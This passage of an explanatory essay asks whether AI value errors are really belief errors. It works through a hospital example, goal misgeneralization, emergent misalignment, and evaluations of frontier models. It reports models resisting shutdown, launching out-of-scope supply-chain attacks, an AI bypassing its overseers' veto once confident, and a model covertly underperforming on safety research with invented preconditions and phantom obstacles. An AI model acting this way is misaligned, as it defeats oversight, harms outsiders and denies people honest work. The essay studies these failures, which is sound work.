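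β represents how good the AI thinks the designer is at writing goals. Suppose the hospital tests its AI only on plans that cause no extra deaths, and writes a goal that mentions only waiting times. A weight of 0, 2 or 20 on deaths would have led to the same choices in every test, so the AI should conclude that it doesn't know the weight, not that the weight is 0. A misspecified goal can therefore also become a gap in the AI's knowledge.

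Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer's map contained dirt, grass and targets, but lava covered 5 per cent of the test map. A robot that followed the written goal literally was liable to drive through the lava. A robot that treated the goal as evidence of what the designer meant mostly avoided it, even with only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier had already sorted those readings into the three familiar terrains. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which misled the literal robot. The sorted terrain also made it harder for the other robot to work out which goals the designer might have meant.

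The Lavaland robot avoided the lava by choosing the route that did best under the worst goal it considered plausible. Uncertainty alone would not have been enough, because a robot that maximises its expected score acts on the average goal. Suppose the hospital AI considers every weight from 0 to 8 equally likely. The average is 4, so Plan A scores 30 − 16 = 14 and beats Plan B. If the AI used the Lavaland robot's rule instead, it would score Plan A with a weight of 8, get 30 − 32 = −2, and choose Plan B.

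The designers chose this caution themselves, and the robot did not infer it from anything they wrote. A drawback is that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. The method also works only if the goals the robot considers include one close to the true goal.

### Misreading people

A machine that learns what people want by observing what they do needs a theory of how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it can't get this theory from behaviour alone. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

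Even a rational person may behave unexpectedly to teach the machine. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a woman makes two items to show a robot how much she likes paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Two staples would be worth 1.02, and one of each would be worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will infer that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, although a robot that took this at face value would infer that she liked both equally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that what a robot should learn from an action depends on the human's whole strategy.

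Theorists disagree more about how much harm a wrong theory of behaviour does than about whether it does any. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small, specially constructed biases in behaviour can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goal. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the goal is at most proportional to the error in the theory, so better psychology would help. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did much more damage than irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a poor reward because they can't see a better one further away. A robot that assumes they considered both will conclude that the two rewards are about equally good.

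A machine can also be wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), this error makes the robot more confident in the opposite of the true goal. Suppose the board once chose Plan A because the only alternative it saw would have cut waits by 40 per cent and caused 10 deaths. With the board's weight, w, of 20 per death, A scored −50 and the alternative −160. If the AI assumes that Plan B was also available, it will infer that 30 − 4w was more than 10, so w must be below 5, which rules out the board's real weight.

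More data can make such an error worse. Suppose the board, whose weight is 20, never reads the figures on deaths and approves eight out of ten plans like A. The AI still assumes that the board approves 95 per cent of the plans it likes and 5 per cent of those it dislikes. Each approval multiplies the AI's odds on w = 2 by 19, and each rejection divides them by 19. If the AI starts from even odds, it reaches 19⁶, or about 47 million to 1, after ten plans. Like the chatbot in Xu and colleagues' model, the AI can't represent the truth, which here is that the board is careless.

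Designers can build an AI to allow for people's careless choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person's choices as the result of their tastes and random errors. But it assumes that the robot already has the distribution of those errors, and random errors don't describe a board that always ignores deaths, because its error is systematic.

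### A machine that learns the right number and still does harm

An AI can also learn every fact about the hospital correctly and use those facts in the wrong formula. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a machine that knows the formula for a person's reward except for one number, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52 × the number. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus.

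If the number is 1, the person loses 50 points when the machine takes the risky action, but the faulty machine scores that action at 54 and takes it whatever the person recommends. This happens 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the person can gain in all the other cases. Adding an off switch changes nothing, because the faulty machine still gives carrying on a higher score.

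The hospital AI could have the same fault if its formula added w × deaths instead of subtracting it. With an estimate of 2 for w, it scores Plan A at 30 + 8 = 38. When it corrects the estimate to the true value of 20, the score rises to 110, so more accurate information about the hospital makes the AI favor the plan more strongly.

Carey considered several repairs. Forcing the machine to obey an order to stop raised the person's average score to 0.9, but the machine could get around this if it could avoid receiving the order. A large reward for shutting down also made machines that were working properly shut down. Compensating the machine for what it would lose by shutting down failed whenever it could gain even a little by avoiding the switch. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole system of beliefs and goals being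 right.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game machine will shut down when asked if certain conditions hold. Two of these are that the human never asks for a needless shutdown and that the machine knows what the human has observed, and a hospital board would struggle to guarantee either.

### Why deference ends

Suppose the hospital will adopt Plan B if the board vetoes Plan A. The AI expects the board to make the wrong decision one time in ten.

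| Probability the AI gives to w = 2 | Best score without the board | Score if it submits Plan A to the board | What the AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 (Plan B) | 12.4 | Submit the plan |
| 95% | 18.4 (Plan A) | 20.0 | Submit the plan |
| 99% | 21.3 (Plan A) | 20.6 | Act alone |

Once the AI is more than about 98 per cent sure, it expects the board's mistakes to do more harm than its own, so it stops deferring. The hospital loses little if w really is 2, but if w is 20, the AI bypasses the board when the hospital most needs a veto.

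Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI may resist correction even before it has finished learning, because it can foresee finishing. It may prefer to avoid being shut down, learn all it can from people and then pursue the goal on its own. It averages over any doubt it can't resolve, so it ends up behaving like a machine with a fixed goal.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten blog, 2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that is certain people want the universe full of paperclips in their favourite colour. Once it asks and learns that the colour is red, it has no further use for people. A hospital AI that considers only weights of 2 and 4 similarly gains nothing by asking, because it scores Plan A at 22 or 14, and both scores beat Plan B's. Even an outright refusal from the board would only convince it that the weight was 4.

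In *If We Succeed*, Russell agrees that doubts that can't be resolved average out, but says the averaging is invalid while a machine can still get more evidence. As long as it can, it has reason to be cautious and ask permission. In an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell added that the paperclip AI could exist only if its designers had given zero probability to everything people really want. He also said that if the designers' hypotheses were only slightly wrong and people still got 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, people would probably be much better off than without the machine.

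Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen before it is certain. He also expected any learning rule people now know how to write to end up far from what they value. According to Astral Codex Ten, the dispute depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong and uncorrectable model of what humans want.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that an assistance-game AI's initial uncertainty gives no lasting protection if the AI learns the wrong goal, because the uncertainty can disappear whether or not the AI has the right answer. The argument does not establish that the AI will learn the wrong goal. Russell's 99.9 per cent figure is a weaker reply because it measures the error by its results, and Yudkowsky's worry is that a small error in the goal could have terrible results.

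### Wanting what the hospital wants

An assistance-game AI wants whatever the hospital wants, under that description, which philosophers call wanting it *de dicto*. An AI with a built-in weight of 20 would want the particular thing that the hospital wants, which is called wanting it *de re*. The two behave alike until the board changes its weight to 15, when only the first AI adopts the new weight. A wrong weight is a false belief only for the first AI.

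Paul Christiano has explained that the definition of an aligned AI as one "trying to do what I want it to do" has this *de dicto* meaning. Wei Dai then asked about an AI that infers a user's wishes with a hand-written algorithm and gets something important wrong. If the error were bad enough, we would no longer describe the AI as trying to do what the user wants, but Dai could not see where that point was. Christiano had no formal definition and thought there might be no sharp line between success and failure. Another critic asked whether an AI that inferred an entirely wrong goal from faulty assumptions about people was mistaken about its user or was pursuing something unrelated.

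One way to classify these errors is by what would change the AI's choice. The AI that was misled by one approval changes its mind after one rejection, so its error is clearly a factual one about what the hospital wants. The AI that can't imagine a careless board is a borderline case, because it needs a new theory of the board before the evidence can help. The AI with the plus sign already knows that the weight is 20, and that knowledge strengthens its preference for Plan A. "Trying to serve the hospital" therefore describes its designers' intention better than its own goal.

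Even without a faulty formula, designers have to decide whose wants count, and when. Russell's open problems include whether a machine should serve a person's present or future preferences, and how to stop it from changing those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Suppose the AI's goal counts only the preferences that the board ends up with. If the AI persuades the board to lower its weight from 20 to 2, it can carry out Plan A for a score of 22 instead of Plan B for 10. Even if it perfectly predicted the persuasion, the four deaths and the board's eventual satisfaction, it would have no reason to stop.

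## Where does the line between belief and value blur inside a trained model?

An assistance-game AI stores its forecasts separately from its estimate of what the hospital wants, so someone can correct either one alone. A simple delivery drone also keeps the two separate. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), a drone sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. Its map is wrong, but its goal is fine. But developers build most of today's AI systems by training a neural network until its behaviour scores well, and nothing in that process forces the network to keep beliefs and values separate.

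### One number for two things

Many reinforcement learning systems learn to estimate how much reward they will collect from each situation onwards. Researchers call this estimate the situation's "value", although it combines a prediction of what will happen with an assessment of how good that is.

Suppose the hospital AI is deciding whether to send a patient home early. The first step frees a bed, which adds 1 point. The second step is a week at home, during which 1 in 10 such patients dies, and each death subtracts 20 points.

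value of being at home = 0.1 × (−20) = −2

value of sending the patient home = 1 − 2 = −1

Keeping the patient in hospital scores 0, so the AI should do that. But suppose training has left it with an estimate of −0.2 for being at home. Sending the patient home now scores 0.8, and the AI does it. Two different faults in training could have produced that estimate:

| | Chance of death in training | Points per death | Value of being at home | Value of sending the patient home |
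|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct training | 10% | −20 | −2 | −1 |
| Records that miss most deaths | 1% | −20 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Penalty set too low | 10% | −2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

This AI has no forecast of deaths and no weight on them, so there is no basis for calling the second row a belief error and the third a value error. After each patient, it moves its estimate a little towards the score it received, so the estimate settles near the average score. An evaluator that could read every number in the network would find −0.2 but could not tell which row it was looking at. The hospital also could not correct the AI by telling it that 10 per cent of these patients die, because the AI has no place to store a death rate.

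Some reinforcement learning systems do learn a separate model of the world, and a large network might represent the risk of death somewhere for other reasons. Language models also seem to contain something like the combined estimate. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026) found a small set of "value neurons" whose activity predicts how well the model's current attempt will turn out, and other neurons that track errors in that prediction. The value neurons also predict the model's confidence well. That makes sense, because if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the expected reward equals the probability of being right.

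*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that language models hold belief, intent and truthfulness as overlapping features spread across the network, with no separate variable for each. If so, the same sentence can come from different hidden intentions, and a small change of context can redirect the model without a traceable change in belief.

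### When a means becomes an end

Beliefs and values can also get mixed before training starts, in the reward function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) opens with an example in which an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

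Developers often learn a reward function from choices like Alice's. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm finds the rewards that best explain which clips they prefer. The usual method assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it. Marklund and colleagues think people also consider where it ends:

appeal of a clip = rewards during the clip + value of the situation at the end

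They prove that if people choose this way, and the clips show single steps from the same starting point, then with enough data the method learns the value of each situation instead of its reward. Longer clips produce a blend of the two. To measure the blend, they define a degree of conflation β, between 0 and 1:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

They ignore differences of scale and starting point, which don't affect choices. Using a main example with three states, they prove that even a little conflation can be disastrous, though it might seem harmless or even helpful because it rewards the AI for making progress as a person would.

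In a numerical version of the example, an agent waits in a common state that earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds 1 time in 100. A successful attempt takes it to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point a turn. From there it can stay put or move directly to the goal, which earns 100 points and sends it back to the common state. A round trip takes 102 turns on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 a turn. Staying on the stepping stone earns −1 a turn, the worst possible result.

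| State | True reward | Value, compared with the common state | Learned reward if β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The stepping stone has a high value because the goal is one move away. With 5 per cent of that value mixed into the reward, a round trip earns (3.9 + 99.95) / 102 = 1.02 points a turn by the learned reward, but standing on the stepping stone earns 3.9 a turn, so the agent stands there forever. With these numbers, any share β above about 2 per cent has the same effect. Under the theorem, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent will end up on the stepping stone if the goal is rewarding enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

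The agent collects the extra points for the stepping stone again every turn, so they never cancel out. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in a promising but unrewarding state. The theorem covers only their three-state example, and they admit their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems.

Something similar happened in practice in 2018, when other researchers trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level, but the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Therapists ask such patients to wait a minute before washing, then longer and longer. An AI that learned to value the one-minute successes might keep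 asking for them forever, since a cured patient would stop coming.

This kind of value error doesn't require a false belief. The people who preferred the clip that ended on the stepping stone were right that the stone leads to the goal, but the agent came to value the stone as an end in itself. Learning what they knew wouldn't correct its error. Similarly, an AI whose reward function directly favours giving penicillin would have no reason to stop if it learned that penicillin doesn't help.

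### CoinRun

A network can acquire the wrong aim even when its reward function is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past monsters and pits. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training.

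The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the monsters and jumped the pits, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but doesn't pursue the intended goal. An agent that loses its skill mainly risks causing accidents, but one that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can do much more harm.

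In another game, they rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so keys were worth hunting for. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. This agent also treated a means as an end, although its reward did not contain that mistake.

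Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later measured how little the coin influenced a standard agent in the game *CoinRun*. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels, then tested it on 50,000 with the coin moved. It got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it 55.50 per cent of the time by bumping into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

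The remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why the wrong goal survives when such levels are rarer still. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese, which is in the top corner in 99 of every 100 mazes. If each maze is worth at most 1 point, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. Training never finds the perfect strategy, and if it stops within 0.01 points of the best average score, it may well stop at running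 to the corner. They propose training against an adversary that picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. The adversary would keep picking mazes with the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learned to go to the cheese.

This rules out the failure in theory, but in experiments, current versions of the method still sometimes failed, though they were more robust than ordinary training. The method also requires a reliable reward in the unusual mazes, so designers must already know what they want there.

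### A wrong goal, or a wrong idea of the right one?

One could say that the CoinRun agent had the right goal and misunderstood it, which would make its error a kind of ignorance. In training, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end always earned the same reward, so the agent lacked the information to choose between them.

Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that fits this description. Their company's proprietary algorithm used the new levels, without any rewards, to generate two guesses about what the reward had been for. A person then looked at a picture illustrating each guess and picked the coin. After further training on that guess, the agent got the coin 71.70 per cent of the time. A cautious version, which pursued both guesses without a person's answer, got it 65.42 per cent of the time. Like the assistance-game AIs, this agent erred because it didn't know the goal, and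 a person supplied the missing fact.

The standard agent had no such gap to fill, because it had learned only one way to behave. It was pursuing something other than the coin, and pointing out the coin would not have changed that. It may not even have had a single wrong goal. The agent in the original experiment had two trained parts, a critic that estimated the value of each situation and an actor that chose the moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images and found them much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic had learned to value the wall and gave its highest estimates just before it, where the coin used to be, but the actor had learned to go right and ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

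It is hard to say which of these, if either, was the agent's goal. Such an agent may be close to the capability level below which Christiano thought it meaningless to talk about alignment. Nate Soares distinguishes an AI with a distorted idea of happiness from one that never pursued happiness. That distinction fits better, and the standard agent looks more like the second.

Sometimes there is no fact about what a correct understanding would be. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and nothing in the training settled this.

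### Training on wrong answers

The connection between knowledge and aims is stranger in language models. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and advocated the eradication of humanity. This effect is now called emergent misalignment.

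Training on incorrect advice, which looks less like sabotage than insecure code does, had the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025). The researchers wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked for ways to make money fast, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

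Wang and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into about 2 million simpler features, and looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning. The most important one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models removed much of their misalignment.

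One proposed explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Training it on wrong answers then strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and those characters also have bad intentions. If this is right, beliefs and values moved together because each character comes with both.

Domingues and colleagues list two competing explanations for why fine-tuned models become misaligned. One is that the model learns the intention that the training data seem to imply, and the other is that features of the training process cause the change. Each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them fairly against each other. To make comparison easier, they tested eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour. They measured lost ability separately, since a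 damaged model can give terrible answers because it has become less capable. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no misalignment. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so "misaligned" may not describe a single change in values.

The effect can be large in small models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that after training on wrong advice, the open model OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time. It normally gives aligned answers more than 95 per cent of the time.

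### Does the model believe the wrong answers?

A study from November 2026 suggests that something other than the false information corrupted the models' values in these results. That would weaken one argument for the reduction claim, which is that if false information corrupts a model's values, true information might repair them.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on wrong answers about harmless subjects: mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and trained the model on each level. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer names Madrid, and a wildly wrong one says the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.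 After training on the worst, over 60 per cent were, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, the more strongly the model disbelieved the answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became.

The trained models gave wrong answers to open questions but still seemed to retain the right ones. When they had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, they gave the right one a higher probability. Truth and falsehood were harder to tell apart with a second measure, a probe that reads the network's internal activity for signs of either.

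Wildly wrong answers differ from mildly wrong ones in more than believability, so the researchers also taught the model individual false facts in two ways. In one set of examples, the model only asserted the falsehood. The other set described a world in which the falsehood was true, along with the consequences. The second method generally left the model believing the falsehood and caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts. Among the models trained on plain assertions, those that still believed the truth more strongly tended to be more misaligned (a correlation of 0.96). The wording of the two sets also differed, so belief may not be the whole explanation, and the experiments cover only two families of models. Filters for harmful content missed almost all of the false examples.

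A model that sincerely accepts a falsehood mostly just has a false belief, while a model that learns to say what it thinks is false picks up something more like dishonesty. This counts against the claim that value errors reduce to competence errors, because the worst-behaved models had the right answers available, and models that knew better before training tended to behave worse after it.

A model's character can also influence its beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared emergent misalignment with ordinary role-play on Llama 3.3 70B. They presented false claims as the model's own, then asked whether it was sure, given that many experts disagreed. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice defended false claims 56 per cent of the time, while one fine-tuned to speak as historical figures defended those figures' outdated beliefs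 only 14.2 per cent of the time.

The model's internal activity changed too. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, claims that denied or excused historical atrocities moved up by 0.28, compared with 0.05 for the role-player's outdated beliefs. Neutral claims hardly moved. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting how plausible a claim sounds in context. But if the model does believe these claims, an evaluator would find a false belief about history and might try to correct it with evidence, even though training on bad medical advice caused it.

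### Which remedy works

Even if beliefs and values are this hard to separate in trained networks, the best reason to keep the distinction is that it predicts which repairs will work.

When Wang and colleagues gave the model they had trained on insecure code 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Giving it 120 examples of correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5 per cent. Health advice contains no information about programming, so it can hardly have worked by correcting the model's technical mistakes. After further training, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. The health advice mostly repaired the model's conduct, but its coding still needed examples of good code.

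It is uncertain how easily such repairs work. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models also seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly push models in and out of misalignment.

Some failures need a remedy other than correcting the model's beliefs or values. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a language model find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated its beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and its values from its choices. They then calculated how much worse each move was than the best move according to those estimates. Letting the model reason before moving cut this gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the estimate of its position became less precise.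 In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway, so neither more accurate beliefs nor a better goal would have helped.

The measurements are rough. Even after the model had reasoned, the estimated values predicted only 45.2 per cent of its moves in new positions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues accept that they can't identify the cause of any particular failure.

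The distinction is useful even for the hospital AI that has only the number −0.2. Suppose the hospital retrains it on complete records, in which 1 patient in 10 dies. If the old records left out most of the deaths, the estimate moves to 0.1 × (−20) = −2, and the AI stops sending these patients home. If instead the penalty was too low, the death rate is the same in both sets of records, and the estimate stays at 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2 until someone changes the penalty. The hospital can tell which repair it needs by checking how the AI was trained, but an evaluator with only the finished network can't.

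## Which errors go away when a model knows more or can do more?

A hospital that has only the finished network can still experiment on it by changing one thing and seeing whether the error goes away. Researchers have done this with many language models by changing the instructions, changing the purpose of the task, or comparing weaker models with stronger ones. If value errors reduce to competence errors about consequences, better information should eventually remove any of them. Some errors do disappear, but others persist and a few get worse.

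### Clearer instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some leading models resisted shutdown when it would have interrupted their work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the cause was ambiguous instructions, though the behaviour could also be a sign of a drive to survive. The models were supposed to finish a set of maths problems and also allow a shutdown, but the instructions didn't make clear which mattered more.

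The DeepMind team built its own version of the experiment. Partway through the problems, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down its machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for it in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When the researchers told it that such a message might come and that it must comply, it did so 84 per cent of the time. They then added that this rule outranked every other instruction, and that complying meant continuing to ask for problems. Compliance rose to 100 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

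An instruction gives a model information about what its users want, but it is also an order. A model with a mild preference for staying on might still obey a clear enough order, so perfect obedience doesn't prove that the preference is absent. Two other tests are more informative. In one, the researchers told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and replace them with a newer model, and compliance stayed at 100 per cent. In the other, they restored the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, although a model that valued survival for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist as before. So in this experiment, avoiding shutdown looks like an instrumental value, a means of finishing the maths.

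Palisade replied that clearer wording had not been enough in its own tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises Palisade's fuller study of thirteen models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

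DeepMind's team tried Palisade's wording and agreed that it worked less well than their own. Thorstad adds that most of the remaining resistance came from one of thirteen models, and that the task involved no significant harm.

Ambiguity seems to explain most of the original finding. Grok 4's 67 per cent is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because the researchers had already told it what to do if the two aims conflicted. It looks more like a wrong priority that a forceful enough order can override. Critics of DeepMind's interpretation also point out that ordering a model not to resist shutdown leaves its underlying reasoning in place, so it might protect its task in some other way that the order doesn't forbid. DeepMind's team does not offer its wording as a general remedy.

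### Knowing the limit and crossing it

Later models have gone beyond limits they seemed to understand. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack outsiders in simulated hacking exercises. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

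When the researchers told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope, the rate fell substantially but not to zero, so part of the problem was probably uncertainty about the rules. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

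Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case for the reduction claim. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, it attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were only simulated. If this were a sincere mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attacks. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

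A defender of the reduction claim could reply that a model may report knowledge when asked but not use it when making decisions at other times. In an earlier experiment, a language model correctly reported a wall and then walked into it. If Mythos 5 has the same problem, asking it the question just before it acts might help. But its bad justifications suggest that it may have adopted a convenient belief because it was already going to attack. In that case, an evaluator that read its reasoning would find a false belief, but correcting that belief might not prevent the attack.

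### The same code with a different purpose

A model can fail at a task because it can't do it or because it won't. OpenAI's researchers had to work out which applied to GPT-6 Astra after colleagues complained about its work on AI safety research. The model added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project, on sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

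*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, describes how OpenAI tested this in a study it published in November 2026. The researchers wrote pairs of programming tasks with the same underlying code, changing only the variable and function names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. They then graded the work against a hidden checklist.

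Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items when the task looked like safety research and about 16 per cent when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI then removed various runs to see what was behind the difference:

| Runs that OpenAI counted | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 |
| Also leaving out runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
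| Also leaving out runs whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Because the code was the same in both versions, a lack of programming skill can't explain the gap. It may well explain many of the remaining failures, since Astra left 84 per cent of the items undone even in the version it did better on.

The last row suggests that ethical doubts caused most of the difference, but it is weaker evidence than the matched tasks. OpenAI did not assign doubts to runs at random, so the runs with doubts may have differed in other ways. The method also relies on Astra's written reasoning, which Astra controls unusually well. Financial Express reports that on one set of tests Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol.

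OpenAI thinks the simplest explanation for Astra's underperformance on safety research is excessive caution. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger, and the researchers found no sign that the model was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its abilities to influence its own release. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who thought the model was uncomfortable with tasks like training other models to evade safeguards. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help.

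The two comments are about different parts of the error. Astra may have mistaken legitimate research for something harmful, and explaining the research might correct that. But the mistake doesn't explain Astra's secrecy. OpenAI wanted Astra to refuse harmful research openly, so a model that understood this would need some other reason to pretend it was doing its best.

Training may have caused the gap, which was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points. In at least some tests, one automatic grader used in that training scored secretly withholding help higher than either open refusal or full effort. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the gap. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the changes that one training dataset had made to the network. Astra's safety work improved and the gap disappeared. This did not identify the cause either,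 because nobody normally trains a model that way. But the subtraction gave Astra no new information about programming or safety research, so Astra must already have had some of the ability it seemed to lack.

### Bugs that a model could have avoided

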